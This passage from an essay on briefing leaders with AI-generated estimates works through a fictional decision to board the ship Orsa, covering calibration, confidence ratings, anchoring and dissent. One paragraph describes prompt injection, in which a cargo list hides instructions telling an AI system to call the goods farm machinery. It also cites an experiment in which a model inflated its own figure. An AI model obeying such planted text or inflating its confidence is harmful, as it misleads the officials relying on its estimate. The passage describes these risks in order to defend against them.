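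But it is hard to make an independent judgement after reading the machine's answer. McMahon cites studies of office workers in which many let the tool's judgement replace their own. Hughes and colleagues give the example of leaders whose sense of threat stays high after an AI report predicts an imminent attack, even though human analysts later suggest a lower risk. An analyst who writes 78% after seeing 80% has added little beyond her approval. She should write down her own figure before she reads the system's answer. Her figures also need to be scored for accuracy, because otherwise the leader may be replacing a machine's untested estimate with an equally untested one from a person.

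The third approach is to show the model's figure only with its track record, for example, "The system rates this ship at 80%. Of 100 ships it rated that way, 65 carried contraband." The leader can then see how accurate such ratings have been and check that nobody has quietly adjusted the result. However, the record may not exist. Some of the British participants asked how anyone could trust a model that serves one narrow purpose and has no history. A record also becomes less reliable when the supplier changes the model or smugglers change their methods. A tired reader may remember the 80% rather than the 65 because it came first.

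The navy's record deserves the most weight for the *Orsa*'s cargo, because it changes the decision. The colonel can lead with the corrected 65%, give the number of ships that supports it and keep the original 80% in the annex. There is no useful record for the chance of an exchange of fire, so an analyst has to supply those figures and say that nobody has been able to test them.

Whichever approach he chooses, the colonel is responsible for the number. Hughes and colleagues assign this responsibility to the intelligence staff who produce the assessment, and the American AI directive assigns it to agency personnel. He can't defend a bad figure by saying it came from the system, because he decided to put it on the slide. The prime minister is responsible for the decision, including her view of how bad it would be to board an innocent ship.

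### Rating analytic confidence in AI advice

Directive 203 gives no guidance on rating confidence when a model did part of the reasoning, so the staff can start with five questions. The *Orsa* results in the last column are invented.

| Question | What supports higher confidence | The *Orsa* |
|---|---|---|
| How good are the sources? | Several recent sources that bear directly on the statement | One photograph, four days old, that shows closed crates |
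| How has the system done on similar questions? | Many scored cases with the same model version | 100 ships with the same rating, but few of them searched at sea |
| Does the figure survive rewording? | Similar figures from different wordings, and opposite questions that add up to about 100% | 76–83% over six wordings; "parts" 80% and "no parts" 22% |
| Does independent evidence agree? | A source that the system did not use | None; an allied service agrees but saw the same photograph |
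| Could someone be deceiving the system or the staff? | No sign of planted evidence, and no incentive to inflate the figure | Smugglers may know that a silent transmitter attracts attention |

To judge the sources, the staff must know which parts of the system's text came from them. McMahon wants an AI tool to cite the original documents, quote their exact words and separate observations from interpretation. In his example, a surveillance report records that a suspected spy drove through red lights and went the wrong way down a one-way street. A tool that reports only that he drove "evasively" has replaced the facts with a conclusion. The *Orsa*'s transmitter was off for eleven hours. If the system writes that the crew "went dark to evade the navy", it has added a motive that nobody observed.

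If the system's figure jumps between 50% and 85% when an officer changes a few words of the prompt, the figure is too unreliable to use. A steady figure can still be wrong, so the staff should also change the facts and see whether the answer changes. For example, an officer could add to a test copy of the file that dockers unloaded the crates before the ship sailed. If the system still gives 80%, it is not using the evidence. McMahon similarly argues that a tool should revise its assumptions when a new report contradicts them.

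Smugglers could stage the photograph, send a decoy, or use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a document that a language model will read. For example, a cargo list on a shipping website might contain invisible instructions for any AI system to describe the goods as farm machinery. Running the request again without the suspect document would show how much the answer depended on it. The model itself may also inflate its figure, as in the experiment by Arghal and colleagues, and the log is the best protection against that.

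The colonel should ask which weakness could overturn the judgement. He shouldn't score each answer and add up the scores, because consistent answers to five rewordings can't compensate for a staged photograph. For the cargo, he might settle on moderate confidence, because the log is fairly large and the figure is stable, but the photograph is old and nothing independent supports it. If he learned that smugglers had begun to send decoys, he would have to drop to low confidence, since the log would describe a situation that no longer existed. For the exchange of fire, he can justify only low confidence.

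### The same briefing, badly and well

This is how the slide might look if the staff condensed the planning system's page in a hurry.

> **Recommendation: board the *Orsa*.** The AI planning system is 85% confident in its recommendation to board. The vessel is highly likely to be carrying missile components. Imagery confirms suspicious crates, and the crew went dark to evade us. Repeated runs of the system and an allied service support this conclusion. We have high confidence that a wider clash is unlikely. Some uncertainty remains, as with any intelligence. Boarding offers the best chance of success, and delay could put missiles in hostile hands. We need a decision by 4 a.m.

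Nothing in it is an outright lie, and it reads smoothly. The second version uses the corrected figure and the prime minister's own threshold.

> **You need to decide by 4 a.m. whether to board the *Orsa*.** There is about a 65% chance (likely) that missile parts are aboard. Our confidence is moderate because the only photograph is four days old and shows closed crates. An AI system made the estimate, and we corrected it because 65 of 100 ships it had rated as highly carried contraband. The staff judge that boarding has a 10% chance of failing or causing deaths, and would raise the chance of an exchange of fire with another state within 14 days from 3% to 10%. Our confidence in these figures is low. Given how you weighed the possible harms, boarding is worthwhile only if the chance of parts being aboard is above 75%, so we advise against it now. A midnight drone flight may show the contents,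 which could change our advice. Commander Vale disagrees and puts the chance of parts at 80%. Colonel Marsh is responsible for these figures.

| First version | What is wrong with it | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| "85% confident in its recommendation" | The number refers to no event that anyone could check | 65% that missile parts are aboard |
| "Highly likely" | The system chose the phrase, which means 80–90% on the British scale | "Likely", after a figure corrected from the log |
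| "Went dark to evade us" | It presents a guess about motive as an observation | Leaves the motive out |
| "Repeated runs of the system and an allied service" | They all relied on the same photograph | Says there is one photograph |
| "High confidence that a wider clash is unlikely" | It puts both ratings in one sentence and hides the effect of boarding | Gives 3% and 10%, then rates confidence separately |
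| "Some uncertainty remains" | It is true of every briefing, so it helps with none | Gives the photograph's age and the flight that could settle the question |
| "The best chance of success" | It compares boarding with nothing and conceals a value judgement | Compares 65% with the threshold from her own costs |
| No dissent and no name | She can't tell who disagrees or whom to question | Names Vale and Marsh |

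The second version leaves out the 55–74% range from the log, which does not change the advice. The colonel can mention it if the leader asks how firm the figure is. The risks to sailors and of a wider clash also count against boarding, so the slide does not need the full calculation. If the estimate had been 78%, he would have needed to show her that those risks could change the advice.

Commander Vale's 80% would reverse the advice, so it should be on the slide. The prime minister should then ask whether Vale has information that the system lacked. If Vale is relying on the silent transmitter, the 65% already reflects it and her figure adds little. If a port official she trusts has just telephoned her, that is new evidence and the 65% is out of date.

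The rest goes into the annex. A useful entry would give the model version, the time and exact wording of the request, the original 80%, the six rewordings and the counts from the log. It would also list the documents the system read. This is close to the American standard for analysts who cite AI tools in open-source work, and the colonel's successor will need the entry to repeat the test.

Nobody has tried either slide on a head of government. Experiments with other readers give some support to the individual choices in the second slide, such as putting the number before the word. It is a guess whether those choices work together for a tired prime minister, so the colonel has to check what the prime minister understood.

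### Finding out what the prime minister understood

Kent learned that a reader had misread the 1951 estimate only because the reader asked him about it. A briefer can check what the leader understood by asking. Before he leaves the room, the colonel asks the prime minister how likely she thinks it is that parts are aboard, and what would change her decision. He can truthfully tell her that he needs both answers for the record.

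A good reply from the leader would be, "About two in three. I would want three in four, so I'll wait for the drone." Other replies show the briefer what to correct.

If she answers "about even", she may have lowered the figure because he also said "moderate". He can explain that the 65% is already the staff's best estimate and that the confidence rating describes how much that estimate might change. If she says "four in five", she is repeating Vale's figure or one from an earlier version of the slide. If she says, "Two to one in favour, so we go", she may be comparing the 65% with 50% instead of with her own threshold.

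She may also have changed her mind about how bad it would be to board an innocent ship, which is her right. Boarding at a 65% chance that the ship has the parts makes sense if she thinks boarding an innocent ship is less than about 1.9 times as bad as seizing the parts would be good (0.65 / 0.35), but earlier she said three times. The colonel should point out the difference once and ask which she means. If she confirms the lower ratio, he should change the advice and record why.

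Repeating "65%" shows only that she remembers it. Asking what would change her decision is a better test, because she can't answer well without connecting the estimate to the threshold and the drone. If nothing would change it, she has decided for other reasons, and the staff should stop refining the estimate and help her carry out the decision safely.

Leaders can have trouble with figures like these. Hughes and colleagues recall that Britain's Covid-19 inquiry heard how Boris Johnson, as prime minister, had struggled with key terms, statistics and charts. His chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, said advisers elsewhere in Europe had made similar complaints about their leaders. A prime minister may not want her cabinet to see that she doesn't understand, so the colonel will get more honest answers if he asks her with only a private secretary present.

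The staff should write down dissent before the outcome is known. Lord Butler's review of the Iraq intelligence called for a culture that values challenge, and Sir John Chilcot's later inquiry stressed that leaders must understand how robust their evidence is. A useful note includes the dissenter's name, figure and reason, and whether she wrote it before or after reading the system's page, rather than only that "some concerns were raised". In the meeting, the colonel could ask the junior and least technical people to speak first, so that the experts don't set the terms as they did in the British exercise.

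Finally, the staff log the forecast. The entry for the *Orsa* would include the statement about the cargo, the system's 80%, the corrected 65%, Vale's 80%, the figure the prime minister repeated, her decision and a space for the outcome. If a search finds parts, the corrected figure gets a Brier score of 0.12 and the two 80% estimates get 0.04. If it finds pumps, the scores are 0.42 and 0.64. One ship isn't enough to show which source is better, but after a hundred, the navy could use the log, rather than principle, to decide whether to rely on the model, the corrected figure or its analysts.

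If the prime minister repeated the figure as 80% when the slide showed 65%, the briefing was at fault, whatever was in the crates. By recording these gaps over a few dozen briefings, her staff will learn whether their format works for her, which no published experiment can show. They can record the gap even if she lets the ship go and no port ever searches it, though the cargo forecast itself can't then be scored.

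### Common failures and how they show

| Failure | Sign |
|---|---|
| The number has no event attached | Two people in the room give different answers to "65% of what?" |
| Someone kept only the most persuasive run | The file holds one answer, or the times show that others are missing |
| The staff copied the system's wording | The slide and the system's page share the same adjectives |
| The record belongs to an older model | The version in the log differs from the version on the page |
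| One source counts several times | Each supporter, when asked, mentions the same photograph |
| The leader discounts twice | Her repeated figure is lower than the slide's, and she gives "moderate confidence" as the reason |
| The leader defers to the machine | She can't name anything that would change her decision |
| The leader has stopped listening after one error | She brings up the last failed boarding but not the number of successful ones |
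| The staff rewrite history | Notes of dissent carry a date later than the search |

Agreement that comes from everyone having read the system's page first is harder to notice, because it looks the same as agreement reached by examining the evidence. The colonel would see it from the times on the analysts' own estimates. If every estimate is later than the system's page and within a few points of 80%, the colonel should treat them as one opinion and find an analyst who hasn't seen the page.
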